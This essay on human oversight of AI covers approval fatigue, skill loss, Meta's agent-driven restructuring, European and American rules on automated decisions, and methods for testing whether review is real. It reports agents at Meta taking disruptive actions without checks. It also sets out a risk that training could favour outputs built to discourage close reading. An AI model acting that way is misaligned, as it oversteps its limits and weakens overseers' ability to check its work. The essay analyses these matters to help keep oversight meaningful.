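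With the same values, a worker who is good at checking also delegates but catches enough mistakes to succeed about 80 percent of the time. An employer who looks only at average results might not notice that the tool helps one worker and harms another's work. The percentages are illustrative, but the model shows that oversight can weaken even when nobody is lazy, careless or mistaken about how good the AI is.

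Employers can make this worse by rewarding AI use itself. According to Semafor's *Meta ramps up AI adoption push* (2026), Meta counted employees' use of AI tools in their performance reviews. That gives workers a reason to delegate even tasks they would do better themselves.

### How oversight fades without a decision

Suppose ten engineers each review 20 code changes a day and spend 20 minutes on each. If agents then raise the number of changes by 220 percent, as happened in Meta's internal code over a year, the engineers have about six minutes for each change. If the company also cuts the team by 60 percent, they have two and a half minutes. An engineer still approves every change, but the oversight has become nominal, though nobody decided to make it so.

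Agents also interrupt people with frequent requests for permission. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will follow its plan or assuming that code is correct if it passes the tests. These shortcuts save time and usually work, so developers can easily keep using them until one fails.

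Over a longer period, people may lose the ability to review the work at all. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this now applies to AI agents. A programmer who stops writing code becomes worse at judging it, and one who uses an agent to learn a new language may never become good at it.

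The supply of new reviewers may shrink too. In the Lancashire mills, piecers learned the minder's job by working beside him for years. Catalini and colleagues expect juniors in office work to lose similar training if agents take over the routine tasks they learn from. Each firm saves money by hiring fewer juniors, but all of them may later be short of people who can check an agent's work.

Skill loss can make removing the reviewer look efficient. In the earlier example, a review was worth $72 when the agent made serious errors in 4 percent of its changes. If the engineer's skills fade and she catches only 30 percent of the errors instead of 60, the review is worth $36, less than its $50 cost. A manager would be right to conclude that the review doesn't pay, even though the agent hasn't improved. The company should compare the cost of keeping her skills up with the losses that a good review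 would prevent.

Weak approval can also affect the next version of the agent, because developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's reactions. If tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and developers treat those approvals as a sign of good work, training may favour summaries that discourage close reading. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and have not measured it.

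Their evidence for skill loss is also preliminary. It includes developers' own accounts, research on earlier kinds of automation, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Some researchers expect users to adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions. This difference explains why agents are harder to supervise, but not how quickly skills fade or whether practice, breaks and other remedies can preserve them.

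Better agents may also make some of those skills unnecessary. If serious errors become rare enough, keeping a large staff ready to catch them would waste people's time. The remaining reviewers would face errors that are rarer and harder to recognize.

### Meta's Project OT

In January 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and his senior managers drew up Project OT (Organization Transformation), a plan to rebuild much of the company's office and software work around agents. Katie Paul of Reuters revealed the details that August in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), using internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people.

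*Meta's secret plan to cut 60% of some teams with AI* (The News International, 2026) describes a plan for AI to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, with minimal oversight from smaller, "talent-dense" teams. Executives considered cutting many teams by up to 60 percent, with rounds of layoffs in May and November. One personnel executive expected the cuts to be at least as large as those of three years earlier, when Meta shed about 25 percent of its staff.

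Meta confirmed the 60 percent figure but said it applied only to scenarios for certain teams, which it declined to name. In a statement reported in Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, the company said the scenarios always included the option of moving people to other jobs.

The new structure replaced product teams of 10 to 20 specialists with "pods" of three to five people, all titled "builder". By June at least 11 units had adopted it. TechSpot reports that a senior leader would oversee 30 to 50 people, while pod leads ran the daily work without formal authority. Gergely points out that a team needs at least six engineers to share emergency duty properly, and that small teams lose knowledge when someone leaves. Some teams that lost 30 to 40 percent of their staff struggled with the work.

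Meta's employees began to resist before the layoffs started. Reuters had reported in March that the company might lay off 20 percent or more of its workforce. Meta required tracking software on American employees' computers that recorded keystrokes and mouse movements, so that AI agents could learn to use a computer as a person does. It also moved some engineers to writing software puzzles for training AI. Many employees concluded that they were training their replacements. The share of favourable answers in an internal survey fell from 74 to 55 percent, and efforts to organize workers gained support.

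On the night of 19 May, hours before Meta's first layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for the round in November. The next day, Meta laid off about 8,000 people, or 10 percent of its staff. It also moved 7,000 people into AI-related jobs. Its personnel chief wrote that the smaller teams would make the company more productive, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026).

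### Whether the agents made Meta more productive

In June Bosworth reported that changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220 percent in a year, while changes that reached users as new or improved features had risen 36 percent. Major technical and security incidents rose 40 percent, and staff spent 70 percent more time on them. An internal post in April blamed agents without proper checks for "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute".

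Most companies would welcome a 36 percent rise in features, though Meta's code grew far more than that and the company was spending heavily on AI. Incidents rose much more slowly than code changes, so incidents per change fell 56 percent, while incidents per feature rose about 3 percent. The agents' changes may therefore have been no more dangerous than people's on average, but Meta made so many more changes that engineers had more failures to deal with. Each incident also took about a fifth longer to resolve, as one would expect if engineers knew less about the code, though other causes are possible.

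The figures don't show how many features Meta would have released without agents, or what the features were worth. Some changes to internal systems may also prove useful later. In July Zuckerberg told staff that agents had not "accelerated in the way that we expected" over the previous four months, but that he expected benefits within three to six months. Agents have improved considerably since then, so Meta's experience in early 2026 is a poor guide to what they can do now.

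### Efficiency and control at Meta

The main purpose of Meta's Project OT was probably to get more work from fewer people. Meta described it as an effort to cut costs, redesign teams and move staff to priority areas. Its executives had studied AI startups in Asia and run trials with small teams. Banerjee and Singh's model predicts flatter hierarchies when AI makes coordination easier, so removing middle managers isn't in itself a sign that Meta wanted more control.

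Gergely thinks Meta was under no financial pressure, since it earned $68 billion in profit on $228 billion in revenue. He suspects that Zuckerberg feared a faster startup. But Meta also planned to spend at least $130 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and analysts expected this spending to use up the cash from its operations, so even a very profitable company might have wanted to save on wages.

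TechSpot reports that Meta meant to spend some of the savings on large pay packages for top AI engineers, and built a tool to identify "Irreplaceable Talent". That spending would have transferred money from dismissed workers to other workers without making Meta more efficient, unless the higher pay brought in people who produced more.

Meta's tracking software is the clearest example of control, because Meta changed employees' working conditions without their consent. But its stated purpose was to train agents. General Electric's record-playback lathe needed a machinist to record each new part, whereas an agent trained on thousands of people's keystrokes might do tasks that none of them had recorded. Employees therefore had good reason to worry about their bargaining power, even if Meta only wanted the data to raise output.

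Counting AI use in performance reviews, as Meta did, is also managerial control, because it rewards how employees work and not just their results. Meta may have done this to improve efficiency if employees were slow to learn useful tools. That explanation would be more convincing if Meta had equally rewarded employees for recognizing when an agent made their work worse.

There is little sign that Meta launched the project to defeat a union. The known organizing efforts gained strength after employees heard about the plan, so they can't explain why executives adopted it in January. On the separate question of whom Meta dismissed, The Next Web reports that 26 employees have sued, alleging that Meta's AI systems targeted workers on medical leave. Meta says that people made all decisions about ratings and promotions, but that statement doesn't cover layoffs.

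Meta's cancellation of the second round of layoffs fits the efficiency explanation, because the company had received warnings about reliability in March and April. It also fits a fear of losing the staff's cooperation. Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. In a later memo, he admitted to mistakes, according to IBTimes UK's *After Axing 8,000 Jobs, Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta 'Made Mistakes'*. Meta also paused the tracking software and let some engineers return to their old teams, but it did not reverse the 8,000 layoffs. Zuckerberg told staff that he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026.

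### Layoffs that employers regret

Other companies besides Meta have had second thoughts. According to Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, the research firm Forrester reports that 55 percent of employers regret laying people off for AI. Forrester expects companies to quietly reverse half of the layoffs they attribute to AI, but by hiring abroad or at much lower pay.

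Hiring people again when AI disappoints fits an efficiency motive, but doing so at lower pay complicates this explanation. If someone abroad does the same work for less, as may have happened at TikTok, the saving doesn't come from AI. If the original salary included a rent, meaning pay above what was needed to keep the worker in the job, the company now keeps that money.

AI may also have taken over part of the job, leaving the new employee with less demanding work for less money. Forrester's figures don't separate these cases, and its estimate of how many layoffs companies will reverse is a forecast. Regret is also weak evidence of motive, since an employer may regret a layoff because the software failed, good colleagues left afterwards or customers complained. Comparing the duties, pay and output of the old and new jobs would show much more about what the company gained.

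## How to keep human oversight meaningful

No general law requires a company to have a person check an AI agent's code before releasing it. Europe and some American states require human involvement in certain decisions about people, such as whether they get a loan, keep a job or lose a social media account. A company that would rather not have a human reviewer can meet some of these requirements with little more than a signature.

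### European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them only when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorizes them or when the person explicitly consents. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the organization must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome.

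Companies could try to avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between two firms. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her only in broad terms how it calculated her score, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. A German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, a refused borrower could get no explanation from either firm, because SCHUFA hadn't made the decision and the lender didn't know how the score worked.

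After this judgment, having a loan officer make the final decision doesn't exempt a credit score from Article 22 if the officer nearly always follows it. But the court didn't say what percentage of decisions must follow the score for reliance to count as strong, so a bank whose officers depart from it in one case out of five can't be sure whether Article 22 applies.

Dutch courts examined Uber's human review in a case brought by drivers who had lost their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that a specialized team investigated each warning from its software, and that two employees had to agree before it deactivated anyone. The first court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* case summary, Uber hadn't shown that its team in Kraków did much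 more than perform "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples of, or figures on, drivers the team had spoken to before deciding whether to make a suspension permanent.

The two courts disagreed about how much a company has to prove. The first accepted a description of the procedure, while the second wanted evidence that it worked. Such evidence matters because a second employee's signature adds no safety if both employees see only the software's warning. The appeal court also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding information about its fraud detection, according to Fountain Court (2023), a set of barristers' chambers whose member Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer. In October 2023 Uber incurred a €584,000 penalty in the same dispute, according to the EU agency Eurofound (2023).

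In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger penalty, fining Uber €824,990,000. According to the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), Uber had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some with low ratings, without human involvement. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent removals. It calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, Reuters reported in a story carried by Euronext. But the fine also covers temporary suspensions, which cost drivers income too. Uber plans to challenge the fine and says that its current policies include human review, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). The 2023 ruling suggests that Uber will need to show what those reviewers do.

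Article 22 itself may change. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected in March that a European Commission proposal would turn it from a prohibition with limited exceptions into something weaker. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a later draft by member states dropped this change. The GDPR amendments were still under negotiation in August, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case.

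### Working conditions under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes into more detail about what a reviewer needs to oversee "high-risk" systems, which include many that screen job applicants, manage workers or score borrowers. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier must design such a system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The supplier must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for the police and border control.

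*Article 26* of the EU AI Act, published on the European Commission's website, requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". "Support" could include enough time, but the Act sets no minimum. The Act's oversight rules also don't protect a reviewer from losing her job because she overrides the system too often. European lawmakers already have a model for such protection in the GDPR, which bars employers from dismissing or penalizing data protection officers for doing their work.

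*Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act's rule on automation bias puts the duty on suppliers and neglects how the system's design and the setting where people use it cause the bias. A supplier can add an on-screen warning, but only the employer can lower a quota of 200 files a day. It is also hard to prove in court that a reviewer wasn't "aware" of a bias.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect six days before the original deadline of 2 August 2026 and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank therefore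 has a reason to install a lending program in November 2027 and change it as little as possible. The regulation also weakened employers' general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and now requires only that they take measures to support that understanding.

The Digital Services Act requires social media platforms to decide appeals under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. This does not give users a right to have a person decide their appeal. A platform might argue that employees who check a sample of decisions are supervising all of them.

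### Britain and the American states

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved human review from before a decision to after it. Organizations can automate most of their important decisions if they tell people, allow them to object and offer human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this has to consider how far profiling produced the result. Reviewing decisions on request is cheaper than reviewing them all beforehand, but it helps only people who ask. In Medicare Advantage, patients appealed fewer than one in ten refusals, even though most appeals succeeded.

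Some American states regulate how insurers refuse care. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary, and software used in the review must consider the patient's own medical history and not rely only on group data. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such refusal personally and use independent judgment. Neither law sets a minimum review time, though a 1.2-second review would be hard to defend under either. These laws do little for patients like those suing UnitedHealth, because federal law governs Medicare Advantage.

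Among rules that cover employment, California's privacy regulations have one of the clearest definitions of human involvement. From January 2027, companies that automate major decisions, including hiring and dismissal, must notify the people affected and, in many cases, let them opt out. A company is exempt if a person knows how to interpret the software's output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The exemption encourages real human review, but it also gives companies a reason to claim they have it when they don't. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in such decisions and has barred them from using it in ways that discriminate, but it doesn't require a human reviewer.

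### Whether reviewers improve decisions

Most policies that require human oversight of government algorithms assume that a competent person with enough authority will improve decisions. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and found little support for that assumption. He argued that people are generally poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so oversight rules can make a bad system look safe while leaving front-line staff to take the blame. He proposed requiring agencies to present evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to let the public examine it.

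Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent and the two together 69 percent. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In general, the combination helped when people were better at the task than the AI and hurt when they were worse, probably because people who know a task well can also tell when to trust the AI.

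Experienced managers, like volunteers in an experiment, can make worse decisions when they overrule a test. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire a yellow applicant over a green one. New employees stayed about 15 percent longer with the test in place, but managers who made more of these exceptions ended up with employees who left sooner. A manager might reasonably accept a shorter stay from a more productive worker, but the limited data on output gave no sign that these workers were more productive.

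Some people override algorithms well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang compared judges with an algorithm used in bail decisions. They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better. An average across all reviewers can therefore hide a few whose overrides improve decisions.

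When a program makes yes-or-no decisions and every error is equally bad, a reviewer's overrides help only if more than half of them are right. Suppose the program makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. If the reviewer overrides 60 of the 1,000, 20 correctly and 40 wrongly, the number of errors rises from 100 to 120.

Errors often aren't equally bad, though. If wrongly refusing a patient a nursing home stay does five times as much harm as wrongly approving one, overturning a refusal is worthwhile whenever the chance that it was wrong is more than one in six. In the example, if all 60 overrides changed refusals into approvals, they would prevent 20 serious errors and cause 40 minor ones, reducing the total harm. An insurer that measures only overall accuracy would still conclude that the reviewer had failed.

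Where the program is clearly better, giving people different work may be more useful than having them check everything. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues gave radiologists an AI's predictions for chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average, while seeing the patient's clinical history did. The study concluded that hospitals would usually do best to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

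Programs have become much better since most of these experiments, so ordinary reviewers now lower accuracy on more decisions. That makes it harder to defend a law that requires a person to approve every decision. The case for appeals remains, because people who contest a decision often supply facts the program never had. People can also choose the thresholds, check random samples of decisions and take over cases with little data, as some suppliers did successfully when they adjusted recommended credit limits.

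But a company that wants to get rid of its reviewers can also cite these studies. It can compare a new program with tired employees who have ten seconds for each file, and conclude that people make too many mistakes. A fair test would also include reviewers who have enough time and the relevant records, and have someone outside the company choose the cases.

### Bargaining over automation

If a company's aim is control over its workforce, better review procedures won't help, and workers need some power over the decision to automate. American unions have sometimes won this by contract. Ben Gantt, a student at Harvard Law School, cites a 1960s agreement that let employers mechanize the docks in return for job security for longshoremen. More recently, screenwriters, actors and casino workers have won protection against AI.

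An agreement like this makes the employer pay for part of what workers lose. German works councils do something similar through their power over dismissals, and plants that have them still buy robots. But such deals mainly protect the people who already have the jobs. They can also delay a useful machine, and customers then bear part of the loss.

An employer can reduce consultation to a formality by holding it after making its choice. The AI Act makes this easy, since it only requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system. The Norwegian union at Kongsberg had much more influence over machine tools because it had hired its own experts and studied the technology for years. Giving representatives the test results, the rejected alternatives and money for independent advice before the purchase would make consultation harder to fake.

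American employers may permanently replace workers who strike over pay or conditions, but not those who strike over an employer's unfair labour practice. Courts haven't settled whether an employer may permanently automate the jobs of workers striking over pay. Gantt proposes that the law presume retaliation when an employer automates jobs during a strike, so that the employer would have to prove a legitimate business reason. It might show, for example, that it had already automated much of the work before the strike, or that the technology improved during it. Courts have some precedent for considering motive. One appeals court treated an employer's secrecy about hiring permanent replacements as a sign that it wanted to break the union.

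The case is harder when the employer argues that the strike itself made people more expensive than machines. Gantt would require specific evidence of the extra costs. A court could also accept output lost to the strike as a business reason, but not the higher pay that workers might win by striking. If higher pay counted, almost any strike for it would justify automation, and little of the presumption would be left.

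Employers could also easily avoid the rule by waiting. It might have covered McCormick, but it would not have covered the Manchester mill owners, who waited years after their workers' strike for a self-acting mule that worked well. Extending the presumption for a year or two after a strike would cover more cases, but employers would also have to defend more purchases unrelated to the strike.

### Liability that stays with the organization

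Companies have less reason to blame a reviewer, a contractor or a program for an error if they must pay for it regardless of who made it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on wrong advice about fares from the airline's chatbot. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars in total. The same principle would apply to errors by a contractor's staff or by a doctor who signs refusals in batches.

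Liability also changes what a review is worth to the company. In the earlier example of an AI agent's code changes, the company dropped a $50 review that prevented an average loss of $60, because it bore only $18 of that loss and its customers bore the rest. If it had to compensate customers in full, it would keep the review.

In practice, many people never claim damages. If customers recover only half of their losses, the review is worth $39 to the company, still less than $50. The law could close this gap by doubling the damages for those who do claim, or by adding a regulator's fine. Fines suit cases like Uber's, where each driver may have lost less than a lawsuit would cost.

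Heavier liability has drawbacks. A lender may refuse borrowers whose cases look hard to defend, or pay for reviews that add paperwork without improving decisions. Companies can also formally accept liability while using contracts to pass it on to a small supplier that couldn't pay, or discipline the reviewer who signed the decision while leaving her quota unchanged. Courts could counter this by asking who set the quota and chose the software, as the court in the UnitedHealth case began to do when it ordered the production of documents.

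### Testing whether the review is real

An outsider can't tell from a signature whether a reviewer read the file. Published override rates help a little. If reviewers at a bank change 1 percent of a program's decisions, the program may be excellent, or the reviewers may be approving almost everything without checking. A random audit can show which. If it finds that the program is wrong in 50 of every 1,000 cases, reviewers who override only 10 have caught at most a fifth of the errors. Without the audit, a company could raise its published rate by having reviewers overturn trivial decisions.

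Minimum review times are easier to enforce, because most software records when someone opens and closes a file. They would rule out the worst cases, such as Cigna's reported 1.2-second reviews. But a reviewer can leave a file open while she answers e-mail, and a fixed minimum wastes time on easy cases. A daily limit on decisions per reviewer avoids the second problem, because she can use the time saved on easy files for hard ones. The company has to pay more in wages under such a limit, so managers who want the reviews to fail would start by raising it.

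A company can measure its reviewers' attention directly by inserting cases with known wrong answers into the normal queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. It removes these cases before they affect anyone. Airport security does this by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, 2005) found that volunteers looking for tools in images resembling luggage scans missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewers of a very accurate program also see errors rarely, so planting more may help keep them alert as well as measure their attention.

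The test needs enough cases to measure reviewers' performance reliably. If reviewers catch 12 of 40 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 18 to 45 percent. A company could also plant errors so obvious that anyone would notice them, or warn its staff when a test is coming. An outside auditor could prevent this by drawing the cases from real mistakes uncovered by successful appeals and random checks.

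Even an alert reviewer may not override the software if doing so puts her job at risk, as it reportedly did for naviHealth's coordinators. A rule like the one for data protection officers would forbid employers to punish an override made in good faith. Employers could still get around the rule by dismissing her for working slowly, since overriding takes longer than agreeing. Banning targets for agreement with the software would help, as would having someone outside her chain of command review any dismissal that follows unusually frequent overrides.

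Written rules like these may change little by themselves. In *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, Thomas Herrmann (2026) writes that everyday work only partly follows management's regulations and depends more on habits that employees develop together. A new reviewer will soon learn from her colleagues whether anyone overrides the program. Herrmann also warns against leaving people with only marginal tasks. Reviewers who sometimes handle a whole case themselves get practice they would miss if they only approved the program's work.

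### Rules for the reviewers

Protecting reviewers is risky when they have their own reasons to decide badly, as loan officers on commission do. An organization that distrusts them can remove the conflict of interest and still keep them. It can stop paying them by volume, keep them away from applicants they know, and make them record a reason for each override. It should also save and check every version of the data they enter. Doing so could have exposed the officers at the European bank who changed customers' figures.

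Assigning cases at random makes it possible to compare reviewers fairly. If two officers receive similar applications and one officer's overrides lead to far more defaults, her judgment or motives are probably worse. The bank could then limit her right to override while leaving it to colleagues who do better than the program, like the successful 10 percent of judges. The comparison takes time, because loans can take years to default and a small branch may have too few cases. It also can't reveal wrongful refusals unless the bank approves a small random sample of rejected applicants, some of whom will default.

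Managers can misuse these rules too. An insurer could investigate every doctor who approves more care than the software suggests and none who approves less, and describe this as preventing misconduct. A regulator could check for this by comparing how often the insurer investigates each kind of override with how often that kind turns out to be wrong.
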